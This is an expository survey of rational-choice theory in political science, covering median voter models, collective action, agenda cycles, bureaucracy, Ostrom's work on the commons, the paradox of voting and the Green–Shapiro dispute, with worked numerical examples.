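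Much of this gap arises because the second group includes 73 rulings by the FTC's own administrative judges, none of whom had attended the training. The parties appealed 92 per cent of those rulings, and without them the rate for untrained judges falls to about 28 per cent. Baye and Wright therefore analysed district judges separately, controlling for the type of case, the plaintiff and the region. In that analysis, training reduced appeals by about 9.5 percentage points in simple cases, a marginally significant result. It had no detectable effect in complex cases, which they identified by terms such as "regression" and "expert report". Higher courts also reversed trained judges less often, but that comparison rests on only 22 appeals and is not statistically significant.

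Judges chose whether to attend, so those who did may already have been more capable or curious. Baye and Wright controlled for the judge's party, antitrust experience and postgraduate degrees, which answers part of this objection. A deeper problem is that their measure of quality depends on appeals. By the late 1990s, about half of circuit cases had a judge on the panel who had taken Manne's course, and a party that loses before a trained judge has less reason to appeal if the appeal judges learned the same economics. The lowest appeal rate in the sample, 17 per cent, was in the Seventh Circuit, where Posner and Frank Easterbrook, both antitrust experts of the Chicago School, heard appeals. Trial judges there may have been unusually good at antitrust, or losing parties may have expected an appeal to fail. A better test would be whether prices rose after the mergers that trained judges allowed.

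Baye and Wright concluded that judges may need more advanced training or court-appointed economists in complex cases. No judge in their sample had used a court-appointed economist, and 73 per cent of the merger rulings were complex. The need may become more pressing as the FTC changes how it challenges mergers. It used to ask a federal judge only for a temporary block and then try the case before its own administrative judge. According to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, it is moving to challenge mergers exclusively in federal court, where generalist judges will have to decide whether a merger is illegal.

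## Rational-choice models in political science

Economists supplied several of the first rational-choice models in political science, but political scientists soon built much of the theory themselves. Two groups did most of the early work. In Virginia, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed public choice, the economic analysis of voters, politicians and officials as people who pursue their own goals. At the University of Rochester, William Riker founded positive political theory, the formal modelling of politics within political science. Its main tool is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

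### Five voters on a line

Suppose five voters are choosing a school budget, and they want $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $6 million and $8 million. Each votes for the candidate whose promise is closest to their preferred amount. If one candidate promises $2 million and the other $6 million, the first wins by three votes to two. The second can win by coming down to $3.5 million, which attracts the voter in the middle. The first then wins again by promising $3 million, and the second can do no better than promise the same.

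According to the median voter theorem, the budget that the middle voter wants beats any other in a two-way vote, so both candidates in a two-person race end up proposing it. In an example with five voters, the middle voter wants $3 million and the average of the five preferred budgets is $4 million. The average would lose to $3 million by three votes to two. The result would be the same if the voter who wants the largest budget came to want $80 million.

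The Scottish economist Duncan Black worked out the median voter theorem for committees in the 1940s, and Downs applied it to political parties. Downs had to assume that politics has one main dimension, such as left to right, that both parties care only about winning, and that the winner keeps its promises.

American parties do not offer identical policies. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1984 that senators from the same state vote differently if they belong to different parties. Many economists therefore adopted a weaker version, in which politicians have policy goals of their own and competition pulls them only part of the way to the middle. Alberto Alesina pointed out in 1988 that even this version requires voters to believe what candidates promise. If voters don't, the winner has no reason to do anything other than carry out the policies she already preferred.

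Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, tested the weaker version on the US House of Representatives. If competition moderates politicians, a candidate in a weak position should moderate more than one in a strong position. A party that barely wins a seat has the incumbency advantage at the next election, while one that barely loses faces an incumbent, though the districts are otherwise much alike. They used 915 contests between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat won between 48 and 52 per cent of the vote. They scored each representative's record from 0 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), using ratings that the campaign group Americans for Democratic Action bases on about 20 votes in each Congress.

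After the next election, representatives from districts that the Democrats had narrowly won scored 21.2 points higher than those from districts they had narrowly lost. Much of this gap must exist because the first group had more Democrats. A narrow win raised the party's chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from similar districts. Multiplying the two gives about 22.8 points, which accounts for the whole gap, so there is no sign that candidates adjusted their positions to their chances of winning. Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, got the same results with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012.

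Lee and colleagues concluded that voters choose between candidates' policies but do not influence them. They added that this reveals little about whether representatives suit their districts, because each party's nominee may already reflect the median voter in its own primary. Voters behave more as Downs assumed. Andrew Hall found in 2015 that when the more extreme candidate narrowly won a primary, the party's share of the general-election vote fell by 9 to 13 percentage points. The theorem's main error is predicting that politicians will respond to this penalty by moving to the middle.

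### Why large groups get less done

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest usually won't organize to pursue it if the group is large, contrary to what political scientists had often assumed. Suppose every $100 that firms spend on lobbying brings their industry $300, shared equally. In an industry of two firms, a firm that spends $100 gets $150 back, so it gains even if the other spends nothing. In an industry of 30, a firm that spends $100 alone gets back $10 and loses $90, even though each firm would get back $300 if all 30 spent $100.

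Inequality can help a group act, because if one of the 30 firms receives half of the benefit, it will lobby alone, and the other 29 will benefit without contributing. Otherwise, Olson thought, a large group needs either compulsion or "selective incentives", benefits that go only to members. His examples included American farm organizations that sold their members cheap insurance. The argument also explains why a few producers often get their way against millions of consumers, each of whom loses only a few dollars. Downs had run into the same problem with voting, since casting a vote takes time and almost never changes the result.

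Olson overstated the effect of size. In the example, a bigger industry gives each firm a smaller share of a fixed sum. But John Chamberlin pointed out in 1974 that some shared goods do not shrink when more people enjoy them. If a new law would save every firm $150, a single firm would gain by paying $100 for it whether the industry had two members or 2,000, although each might wait for another to pay. Environmental and civil-rights groups were also growing quickly while offering their members few private benefits. Jack Walker found in 1983 that many such groups had started with money from foundations, governments or rich individuals, which Olson had largely overlooked.

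### Virginia and Rochester

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock considered what voting rule people would choose if they did not yet know which side they would be on. Suppose that under simple majority rule a citizen expects to lose $500 a year from decisions other people impose on her and $100 in time spent reaching agreement. Under a two-thirds rule she expects to lose $200 from imposed decisions and $250 in time. She should prefer the two-thirds rule, which costs her $450 in all instead of $600. With other numbers she might choose differently, so simple majority rule has no special claim to be the best.

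Buchanan and Tullock asked what governments should be allowed to do as well as what they would do, and they preferred price theory to game theory. Buchanan trained doctoral students at the University of Virginia, and the group later moved to Virginia Polytechnic Institute and then to George Mason University. In 1963 he and Tullock began holding conferences on "non-market decision making". The participants formed a society, and its conference papers grew into a journal. In 1968 the society became the Public Choice Society and the journal became *Public Choice*.

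Riker began by building up the political science department at Rochester. Damiani reports in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, a chapter of his history of Riker's work, that Rochester had no final-year political science students in 1959. But the university had a large endowment, much of it from Joseph Wilson of Xerox, and it hired Riker in 1961. He became chairman of the department in the autumn of 1962 and sent his new colleagues a memo proposing a doctoral programme built on game theory, decision theory and statistics. He expected a long discussion, but they agreed at once.

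Every graduate student took Riker's seminars on game theory and positive political theory. Many had studied mathematics, physics or engineering, and Riker later set up a summer course in calculus and matrix algebra for those who had not. He does not seem to have required any economics. Riker was not a mathematician, but several of his students were, and they soon proved results that he could not have proved.

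The Rochester group shared the Virginians' society and journal, and Riker became the society's president in 1966, directly after Buchanan and Tullock. His graduates took the approach first to Carnegie Mellon and later to Caltech. They also published in their discipline's main journal, the *American Political Science Review*, where other political scientists were almost certain to come across their work.

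Sonja Amadae and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita deny that the use of rational-choice models in political science was economics imperialism, partly because political scientists adopted game theory before most economists saw its value. Damiani largely agrees in the conclusion to *Looking for a Science of Politics* (2026). Becker had applied the existing theory of prices to discrimination, whereas the voting theorists had to invent formal versions of political ideas. Damiani makes an exception for Riker's early hope that politics would have equilibria as predictable as market prices.

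### Majorities that go round in circles

One of Riker's students did much to destroy that hope. The difficulty is easiest to see when three councillors can afford only one project.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Park | Road | School |
| Councillor 2 | Road | School | Park |
| Councillor 3 | School | Park | Road |

Suppose a council is choosing between a park, a road and a school. One majority prefers the park to the road, another prefers the road to the school, and a third prefers the school to the park. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each councillor's preferences are consistent, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. A chairman who wants the park can first hold a vote between the road and the school, which the road wins, and then one between the road and the park, which the park wins.

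Riker thought this had happened in Congress in 1956. A majority of the House supported federal money for building schools. Opponents of the bill helped pass an amendment that limited the money to desegregated schools. This turned southern Democrats against the bill, which then failed. Damiani notes that Riker returned to the case often, but historians and political scientists have disputed several of his reconstructions.

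Cycles become much more common when a policy has several dimensions. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976) and *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) show that a series of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. For example, if three representatives are dividing $90 million between their districts, and each votes for any change that gives his own district more, any division can be outvoted by another that gives two of the districts more.

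| Proposal ($ million) | A | B | C | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First | 45 | 45 | 0 | A and B |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 30 | A and C |
| Third | 85 | 5 | 0 | A and B |
| Fourth | 20 | 20 | 20 | B and C |

If A controls the agenda, he will stop after the third vote. In a fourth vote, the majority would choose a plan that wastes $30 million and leaves every district worse off than at the start. McKelvey proved that an agenda can lead even to Pareto-dominated outcomes like this one, under fairly weak assumptions about preferences.

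The proof shows that a path exists, but not that anyone will follow it. B accepts the first proposal only because he doesn't foresee the second. In 1989 Feld, Grofman and Miller also showed that it is much easier to lead majorities towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

Real legislatures seldom behave as the theorem allows, and in 1981 Tullock asked why they were so stable. Kenneth Shepsle, another of Riker's students, and Barry Weingast answered that legislatures limit what members can propose. Suppose three legislators want to spend these amounts, in millions of dollars, on schools and roads: 10 and 40, 20 and 10, and 50 and 30. If separate committees handle the two subjects and the chamber votes on one at a time, it will spend the median amount on each, 20 on schools and 30 on roads. If each legislator wants a policy as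 close as possible to his own, the second and third would both prefer 25 and 25. But the rules don't allow a vote on that package, and neither change can win a majority by itself. Shepsle and Weingast called the result a structure-induced equilibrium.

Their work also changed how political scientists explained the power of committees. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast argued that this power comes more from negotiating a bill's final text with the other chamber, when committee members can drop amendments they dislike, than from the committee's rights to propose and block bills. They considered those rights insufficient because other members can amend the committee's proposals or force a blocked bill to the floor.

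Riker had already seen a problem with this kind of answer. Legislators choose their own rules, so a majority that dislikes the likely result can try to change the rules, and the cycle may start again over that choice. In *Legislative Leviathan*, Cox and McCubbins (2007) offer one reason this seldom happens in the House. They describe the majority party as a cartel that takes over the power to make the rules, so changing a rule means defeating the party leadership, which is much harder than winning one vote on roads.

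By 1980 Riker had concluded that politics has "no fundamental equilibria to predict", and he spent much of his remaining career studying how politicians manipulate agendas. Peter Ordeshook, his former student and co-author, replied that markets are not really stable either. He argued that economists' equilibria are features of their models, and that political scientists would have to develop the theory themselves rather than borrow a finished one.

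### The budget-maximizing official

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the Defense Department, applied the idea of agenda control to government agencies in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials want the largest possible budget, since pay, power and reputation tend to grow with it. The legislature knows how much it values a service but not what the service costs, which only the agency knows.

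Suppose each new road costs $7.5 million. The first is worth $10 million to the legislature, the second $9 million, the third $8 million, and so on. The legislature would do best with three roads, which are worth $27 million and cost $22.5 million. But the head of the highway agency offers six roads for $45 million, or none. Six roads are worth exactly $45 million, so the legislature has no reason to refuse. The agency builds twice as many roads as it should, and the public loses the $4.5 million it would have gained from three.

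Later research weakened both main assumptions of the budget-maximizing model of bureaucracy, that officials want their agencies to grow and that legislatures can do little to control them. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that American federal officials in fast-growing agencies earned little more than others, so pay gave them little reason to want growth. Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior British officials preferred small, interesting policy units close to ministers to large departments with routine work, and in the late 1980s they accepted the transfer of much of that work to separate agencies. Legislatures also have more control than the model assumes. They can ask an agency for the price of three roads as well as six, order audits and hear complaints. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found in 1983 that the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases had followed changes in the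 views of the congressional committee that oversaw it.

Niskanen later gave up the claim that officials maximize their total budget, and said instead that they maximize the part they can spend as they like. The revised claim is more plausible, but it no longer implies that government will be too big, since an official may prefer a comfortable office to more roads.

The model works better where officials can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied school districts in Oregon, where voters had to approve the budget and a fixed, often very low amount applied if they refused. Suppose the median voter wants $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If refusal means $8 million, she will accept up to $12 million, but if it means $4 million, she will accept up to $16 million. As the model predicts, Romer and Rosenthal found higher spending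 in many districts where the alternative was worse.

### Ostrom and the commons

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share one, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage to the grazing, or $20 per herder. The owner gains $80, so he adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each earns $100 but loses $200. Olson's 30 firms have the same problem, and neither Hardin nor Olson expected such groups to solve it without outside help. Hardin thought the pasture needed either private owners or government control.

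Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, had reason to doubt this. For her doctorate, she had studied water users near Los Angeles who pumped from the same underground basin and negotiated limits on pumping among themselves before seawater could ruin it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared many such cases that anthropologists, historians and others had described.

The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule, recorded in 1517, that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Villagers could easily check this because they could see how much hay their neighbours had. In Alanya, Turkey, fishermen drew lots each September for a list of fishing spots, and each boat then moved one place along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisherman who found another boat in his spot on a good day had good reason to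 object. In parts of Spain, farmers took irrigation water in turn, and the next in line watched the man before him.

These arrangements solve the problem, which had puzzled theorists, of who will watch for cheats. Everyone benefits from the watching, so each user would rather leave it to others. In Alanya and Spain, people did it as a by-product of looking after their own turn. Ostrom also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries where the boats were too numerous or too different for their owners to agree.

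Elinor Ostrom used game theory to explain her findings and tested it in the laboratory. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reports that people who share a resource in an experiment take less and earn more if they can talk to each other. Standard game theory predicts no such effect, because a promise that nobody can enforce does not change the incentive to take more. Participants also paid from their own earnings to fine those who took too much.

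The lecture also cites large studies of forests around the world and of irrigation in Nepal, which cast doubt on the belief that governments always manage such resources better than their users. In Nepal, farmers' rough canals often delivered water more fairly than modern ones built by the government. Because the rough canals needed constant repair, upstream farmers relied on the labour of downstream farmers and had to leave them enough water. A permanent concrete dam removed the need for that labour, so the downstream farmers lost their bargaining power. An engineer, or a theorist who had never asked who repairs the canals, would easily miss this effect.

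Ostrom concluded that Hardin had described what happens when users cannot communicate or change the rules. In her revised theory, people can often change the game, and many will cooperate if they expect most others to. She listed eight features that long-lasting systems tended to share, including clear membership, users who help make the rules, monitors who answer to them, and penalties that start small. A small first fine makes little sense in Becker's model if it is less than the gain from cheating, but it can remind an offender that others are watching and reassure other users.

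Ostrom had drawn the list from cases she already knew, so it needed an independent test. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for most of the list. It is harder to apply to the atmosphere or the open ocean, where billions of users cannot meet to agree on limits or monitor one another.

### What political scientists kept

Political scientists still teach the median voter theorem as a benchmark and use it for committees and votes on a single question, but few expect competing parties to converge fully. Olson's account of why people leave collective efforts to others is standard, though most scholars have dropped his general claim about group size. Ostrom's account of when people do contribute is also standard. McKelvey's theorem is mathematically sound and led political scientists to study agendas and procedures closely, but hardly anyone now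 expects legislatures to wander from policy to policy. In research on bureaucracy, models of how legislatures delegate and supervise work have largely replaced Niskanen's model.

Riker's favourite result has also lost influence. His "size principle" held that politicians form coalitions just large enough to win, because every extra partner takes a share of the prize. But parties in Scandinavia have often governed without a majority, and many cabinets elsewhere include more parties than they need. In 1989, David Baron and John Ferejohn replaced Riker's theory with a model that specifies who may propose what, and when. If three members are dividing $90 million by majority vote, and a new proposer is chosen at random after every rejection, each can expect $30 million on average from waiting. The first proposer therefore offers $30 million to one colleague, keeps $60 million and wins. Proposers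 in laboratory experiments have an advantage, but they usually keep less than the model predicts.

Damiani reports that articles using game theory in the discipline's leading journal seem to have peaked in the 1990s. In the same decade, Donald Green and Ian Shapiro attacked the empirical record of rational choice. Formal theory has since become an established specialty within political science, but it is far from the general science of politics that Riker wanted.

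## The dispute over testing rational choice theory in political science

Rational choice theory has had particular trouble explaining why people vote. If people vote only to get the result they want, hardly anyone should vote in a large election, yet about 130 million Americans voted in the 2008 presidential election. Theorists revised their models in several ways to account for turnout. In the 1990s, the Yale political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro cited such revisions as evidence that rational-choice theorists protected their models instead of testing them.

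### What a vote is worth

Riker and Ordeshook gave the voter's calculation its standard form in 1968:

R = pB − C + D.

R is the citizen's net reward from voting, and she votes if it is above zero. B is how much better off she would be if her candidate won, p is the probability that her vote decides the election, and C is the cost of voting in time and trouble. D is any satisfaction she gets from voting itself, regardless of who wins.

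In an American presidential election, one vote matters only if the voter's state is tied and the presidency depends on that state. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the presidency depends on the state, and a 1 in a million chance that the state is tied when it does, the vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls to estimate these chances a week before the 2008 election. They put the chance of casting a deciding vote at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter, and at 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

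Suppose a citizen would gain $10,000 if her preferred candidate won. If her chance of casting the deciding vote is the average one in 60 million, her expected gain from voting is about a sixtieth of a cent. In New Mexico, it is a tenth of a cent. If voting takes $10 worth of her time, the win would have to be worth $600 million to the average voter before she had a selfish reason to vote.

Equilibrium analysis does little to explain why people vote when they find it a burden. It can't be an equilibrium for nobody to vote, because a single vote would then decide the election. But Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1985 that when citizens are unsure how burdensome others find voting, almost the only people who vote in a large electorate are those who find it no burden or enjoy it.

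In 1974, John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina had proposed another repair, in which citizens ignore the probabilities and avoid the choice they might regret most. Someone who abstains and sees her candidate lose by one vote regrets losing $9,990, while someone who votes needlessly regrets losing only $10, so a citizen who follows this rule votes. Critics replied that a person who reasoned this way would never cross the road to a polling station, because she might be run over.

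The lasting repair was to add D, which Riker and Ordeshook said included the satisfaction of doing one's duty and of affirming support for a party. With pB at a sixtieth of a cent, however, the equation reduces to little more than the claim that people vote when D is greater than C. If the only evidence of a citizen's D is that she voted, the theory fits any turnout from zero to 100 per cent. It survives as a thin theory that no longer explains why anyone votes.

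Ordeshook later protested that nobody calls it a tautology to say that people enter restaurants because they are hungry. He added that he and Riker had mainly wanted to show that voters respond to how close an election is. His comparison is partly fair, but we can tell whether someone is hungry without watching her eat, such as by asking when she last had a meal. Riker and Ordeshook had a similar measure in survey questions about civic duty. But a person's habit of voting may be what leads her to tell an interviewer that voting is a duty, in which case her answer does not explain the habit.

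### Voting for other people's benefit

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan expanded B, the benefit a voter gets if her candidate wins, to include benefits to other people she may care about. They left D, the term for civic duty, unchanged. If a voter thinks the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $50 better off, the total benefit is $15 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of bringing that about is worth $250. If she cares about a stranger a tenth as much as about herself, her vote is worth $25 to her, more than the $10 it costs.

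Science News' *Counting how votes count* explains that the argument depends on whether the payoff grows at least as fast as the chance of a decisive vote shrinks. In a country of 3 million people, where a vote has a 1 in 600,000 chance of being decisive, the total benefit would be only $150 million, but the expected benefit would again be $250.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple proof that the chance does not usually shrink much faster than this. Suppose an election has a million voters and the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning. She could win by about 500,000 different margins, so the average probability of each margin is 1 in 5 million. Assume that the probabilities of the possible results form a single peak, on the favourite's side. They then rise steadily from a landslide for the underdog towards the peak, and a tie lies closer to the peak than any of her winning margins.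 A tie is therefore at least as likely as her average winning margin, 1 in 5 million. In general, the chance of a tie is at least 2q/n, where n is the number of voters and q is the underdog's chance of winning.

The bound is of little help where the result is nearly certain. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, welcomed Ord's proof but pointed out that the chance of a tie in California is much lower than 1 in 20 million, although fewer than 20 million people vote there. Recounts are a smaller problem than they seem, because when officials and courts settle close results, one more vote slightly improves a candidate's chances over a range of margins instead of deciding the election at only one margin. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, the first count put the Republican ahead by 215 votes, and the Democrat eventually won by 312.

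If voters care about others, the theory makes some predictions that could turn out to be false. Turnout should rise when an election is close and much is at stake, it should not fall just because the electorate is large, and people should choose candidates more for the country's benefit than for their own. Surveys give the last prediction some support, since Americans' opinions of the national economy have generally predicted their votes better than their own finances have. But a selfish voter might also judge a government by the national economy, because it is a better sign of the government's performance than her own finances are.

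Gelman claims that voting can be rational for someone who cares about others and expects a close, important election, though he does not believe that economic rationality is why people vote. He defends voters against the charge of irrationality but leaves open why so many people also vote in safe states.

### Green and Shapiro's charges

Fiorina asked in 1990 whether turnout was "the paradox that ate rational choice theory". Donald Green and Ian Shapiro thought turnout was only one case of a more general problem. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), they reviewed research on turnout, collective action, legislatures and party competition, the areas of American politics where the approach was most highly regarded. They concluded that it had produced a great deal of theory but very few successful applications, and that proper tests had tended either to undermine the theory or to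 support claims so banal that they hardly needed a model.

Their first complaint was that when a prediction failed, theorists changed their assumptions about people's goals, information or attitude to risk until the model fitted. To explain why people vote, for example, theorists tried equilibrium, regret and duty in turn. With so many assumptions to adjust, two rational-choice models could make opposite predictions about the same event, and it was hard to say what behaviour would count against all such models.

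Green and Shapiro also found that many tests were badly framed. Some models depended on quantities nobody could observe, and researchers often looked for evidence that fitted a model without asking whether another explanation fitted as well. For example, turnout tends to be higher in close elections, as the equation implies, but campaigns also knock on more doors when a race is close, so a citizen may vote because a canvasser reminded her to. To support the equation, a researcher would have to separate the effect of closeness itself from the effect of canvassing. Green and Shapiro proposed that a model should get credit in proportion to the plausibility of the explanation it outperforms.

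Critics also complained that theorists set arbitrary limits on where the theory applies. A theorist might say that voting takes too little effort for people to bother calculating, and that the theory works better where the stakes are higher. That could well be true, but unless he says in advance how high the stakes must be, he can exclude any subject on which the theory does badly. He also needs to explain why he still uses the theory to analyse which candidate people vote for, a choice with equally small stakes.

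Green and Shapiro traced all these faults to the ambition to find a universal theory of politics. Someone who believes a single theory must explain everything will repair it after each failure instead of accepting that it explains some things and not others. They recommended "partial universalism", the view that people's pursuit of their own advantage explains part of what happens in every area of politics but seldom all of it. They wanted political scientists to look for generalizations of moderate scope and to ask how much strategy, habit, culture and psychology each contribute to a given result.

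### How the theorists replied

The journal *Critical Review* devoted a double issue to the book in 1995, and Yale republished thirteen of the issue's essays, with a rejoinder by Green and Shapiro, as *The Rational Choice Controversy* (Friedman 1996). Many contributors were prominent rational-choice theorists, including Ferejohn, Fiorina, Ordeshook and Shepsle.

Fiorina argued that the theory is meant to predict changes at the margin. An economist who cannot explain why people buy coffee can still predict that they will buy less when its price rises. Similarly, a theory that fails to explain why half the electorate votes may still predict when turnout will rise. This defence works well for the costs of voting. A reform that saves a citizen half an hour is worth several dollars to her, and turnout seems to rise a little when voting becomes easier.

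The same defence does not work for closeness if voters are selfish. The expected gain from voting rises from a sixtieth of a cent in an average state to a tenth of a cent in New Mexico, and it is hard to believe that anyone would vote because of the difference. If voters value a benefit to a stranger a tenth as much as a benefit to themselves, as Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan assume, the gain rises from $25 to $150, which might well matter. So a theorist who wants to predict how turnout varies with closeness still has to specify what voters care about.

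Fiorina also thought that Green and Shapiro defined an empirical contribution so narrowly that hardly anyone in political science had made one. He was right that a model can be useful before anyone has tested it. The theorem about majority cycles, for example, led researchers to examine how legislatures set their agendas, though it was the later studies that showed what legislatures do.

Daniel Diermeier objected that the standards did not fit the most successful sciences either. Astronomy illustrates his point. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it. This was theorizing after the fact, but observers found the planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers supposed another unseen planet, but nobody found it, and Newton's theory had to be replaced.

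Green and Shapiro's critics were right that scientists may repair a theory after a failure. Proposing Neptune was a successful repair because astronomers could look for the planet with a telescope, without relying on the orbit of Uranus. A sense of duty that theorists infer only from the fact that people vote lacks such independent confirmation, as did the planet once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

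Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, gave the fullest philosophical answer. A political theorist at Rochester, he admitted a troubling gap between the sophistication of the models and the quality of the tests. But he denied that theorists who specify people's goals are retreating. He called thin rationality "nearly empty", so nobody can build a usable model without saying what the people in it want, what they know and how they feel about risk. If the model fails, the theorist has probably misdescribed the situation and should try again. Models with different assumptions will make different predictions, and the failure of one does not refute the others.

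That is a fair account of how people build models, but it leaves open when they should stop revising them. If every failure shows that somebody described the situation wrongly, researchers never test the assumption of rationality. Johnson replied that researchers can judge a whole tradition only against its rivals, and that Green and Shapiro had offered none. To say where rational choice stops applying, he argued, they would need a theory of what replaces it there, which would be the kind of general theory they distrusted. He also argued that social scientists should try rational explanations first, because we cannot make sense of what people do without assuming that their beliefs and desires are more or less consistent.

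The demand for a rival theory goes too far, since researchers can show that a drug works no better than a placebo before anyone has found a better drug. The demand is more reasonable as advice about what to do next, because researchers cannot learn what to study instead from a list of failures.

Johnson applied his argument to Green's own work. Green and a co-author had examined why white Americans opposed court orders that sent children by bus to schools in other neighbourhoods to end segregation. Self-interest had little or no effect on people's opinions of busing, but it affected who joined the protests. Green inferred that people think differently when forming an opinion than when deciding whether to act. Johnson thought this explained very little and sketched an alternative. Giving an opinion in a survey takes almost no effort and may please one's friends, and a family untouched by busing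 may fear that its children will be next. Protesting takes time, so mainly the people directly affected do it.

His explanation is plausible, but he devised it after seeing the results, which is what Green and Shapiro had complained about. It would be more convincing if somebody used it to predict something new, for example that opposition is strongest among unaffected families in the districts most likely to receive the next court order.

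Gary Cox, co-author of *Legislative Leviathan*, argued in *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory* (1999) that Green and Shapiro's book was better designed to illustrate faults of method than to show that the approach had contributed nothing. Critics can show that a fault exists by finding studies that have it, but to show that there are no successes, they have to look just as hard for successes. Cox also maintained that research had confirmed some claims specific to rational choice theory.

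His own work on electoral systems provides a promising example. Until the 1990s, most Japanese districts elected several members of parliament, and each voter had one vote. In a district with three seats, the contest is often between the candidates in third and fourth place. Supporters of the fifth-place candidate can affect the result only by switching to one of those two, so the model predicts about four serious candidates. In general, it predicts one more candidate than there are seats. Steven Reed reported in 1990 that Japanese districts did tend towards this number. He thought that politicians and voters had reached it slowly, by trial and error, which supports the predicted equilibrium more than it supports the idea that voters calculate.

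The example also suggests a principled reason why the theory might be better at explaining how people vote than whether they vote. Someone already in the polling booth has spent the time and effort to get there, and switching candidates takes no more time. Even a tiny chance of affecting the result may therefore be enough reason to switch, unless she would rather show loyalty to a favourite.

### A postcard about the neighbours

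Green spent much of the following years running experiments on turnout. In the best known, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, began with Riker and Ordeshook's equation and asked what D consists of. They divided it into an inner part, the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and a social part, the pride or shame people feel when others may find out whether they voted. The social part grows with the chance that others will find out. In a simple version, a citizen votes if

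pB + I + πS > C,

where I is the inner satisfaction, π the chance that others learn whether she voted, and S how much their opinion matters to her. Take someone for whom voting costs $10, duty is worth $4 and her neighbours' opinion $40. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they will find out, the left side comes to about $6 and she stays at home. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, it comes to $24 and she votes.

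The experiment raised that chance for some people and not for others. It covered 180,002 households in Michigan before the August 2006 primary. Eleven days before the vote, the researchers sent one of four mailings to randomly chosen households, about 20,000 for each mailing, and sent nothing to the remaining 99,999. All four mailings urged people to do their civic duty. The researchers then checked the public records, which show who voted but not for whom.

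| Mailing | What it added to the appeal to duty | Turnout | Gain over control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | Nothing | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Hawthorne | Researchers would study the household's turnout | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Self | The household's own voting record, with a promise to send an update | 34.5% | 4.9 |
| Neighbors | The same for the household and its neighbours | 37.8% | 8.1 |

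The Neighbors mailing raised turnout more than any mailing previously tested in a randomized experiment, and about as much as a visit from a canvasser. It cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing. Gerber and colleagues calculate that it would raise turnout among all eligible citizens by about 6 percentage points, whereas reforms that make voting easier, such as voting by post, are thought to add 3 points or less. Social pressure also had about the same effect on people who seldom voted as on regular voters, after adjusting for their different baseline turnout rates.

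The experiment addresses part of the old objection to D. The researchers varied social pressure themselves and then measured turnout, so they did not have to infer the pressure from the fact that people voted. Rational-choice theorists can easily accept the result, since shame lowers utility and people avoided it. But they could not have predicted from the equation that shame would matter more than convenience.

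It is less clear how much of ordinary turnout the result explains. Almost 30 per cent of the control group voted without getting a postcard. The sample contained only people who had voted in 2004, and left out households likely to vote by post or in the Democratic primary, which had no important contests. A quiet primary also leaves many people who could be persuaded to vote. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, reports that the effect was weaker in a later presidential election. Many recipients of the Neighbors mailing rang the number printed on it and asked the senders never to write again.

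Shapiro took a different route from Green, arguing that political scientists should choose their problems before their methods. In his chapter of *Problems and Methods in the Study of Politics* (2004), which he edited with Smith and Masoud, he conceded that theory always influences what people choose to study, but still distinguished choosing a subject because it matters from choosing it because it suits a favourite technique.

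### Protest, and a partial peace

Others had already made that complaint more forcefully. In October 2000 someone using the pseudonym "Mr. Perestroika" e-mailed American political scientists to complain that a small group ran the American Political Science Association and its journal, the *American Political Science Review*, and that the journal favoured statistics and game theory over other kinds of research. Many scholars who worked with history, interviews or long fieldwork joined the protest. They wanted the association to hold competitive elections and the journal to publish a wider range of work.

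The protesters criticized rational-choice work, as Green and Shapiro had, but the two groups disagreed about the remedy. Green and Shapiro wanted rational-choice models to face stricter, mostly statistical tests, while many of the protesters thought that statistics already took up too much of the journal. The association founded a second journal, *Perspectives on Politics*, which first appeared in 2003 and was open to more kinds of research and to writing for non-specialists.

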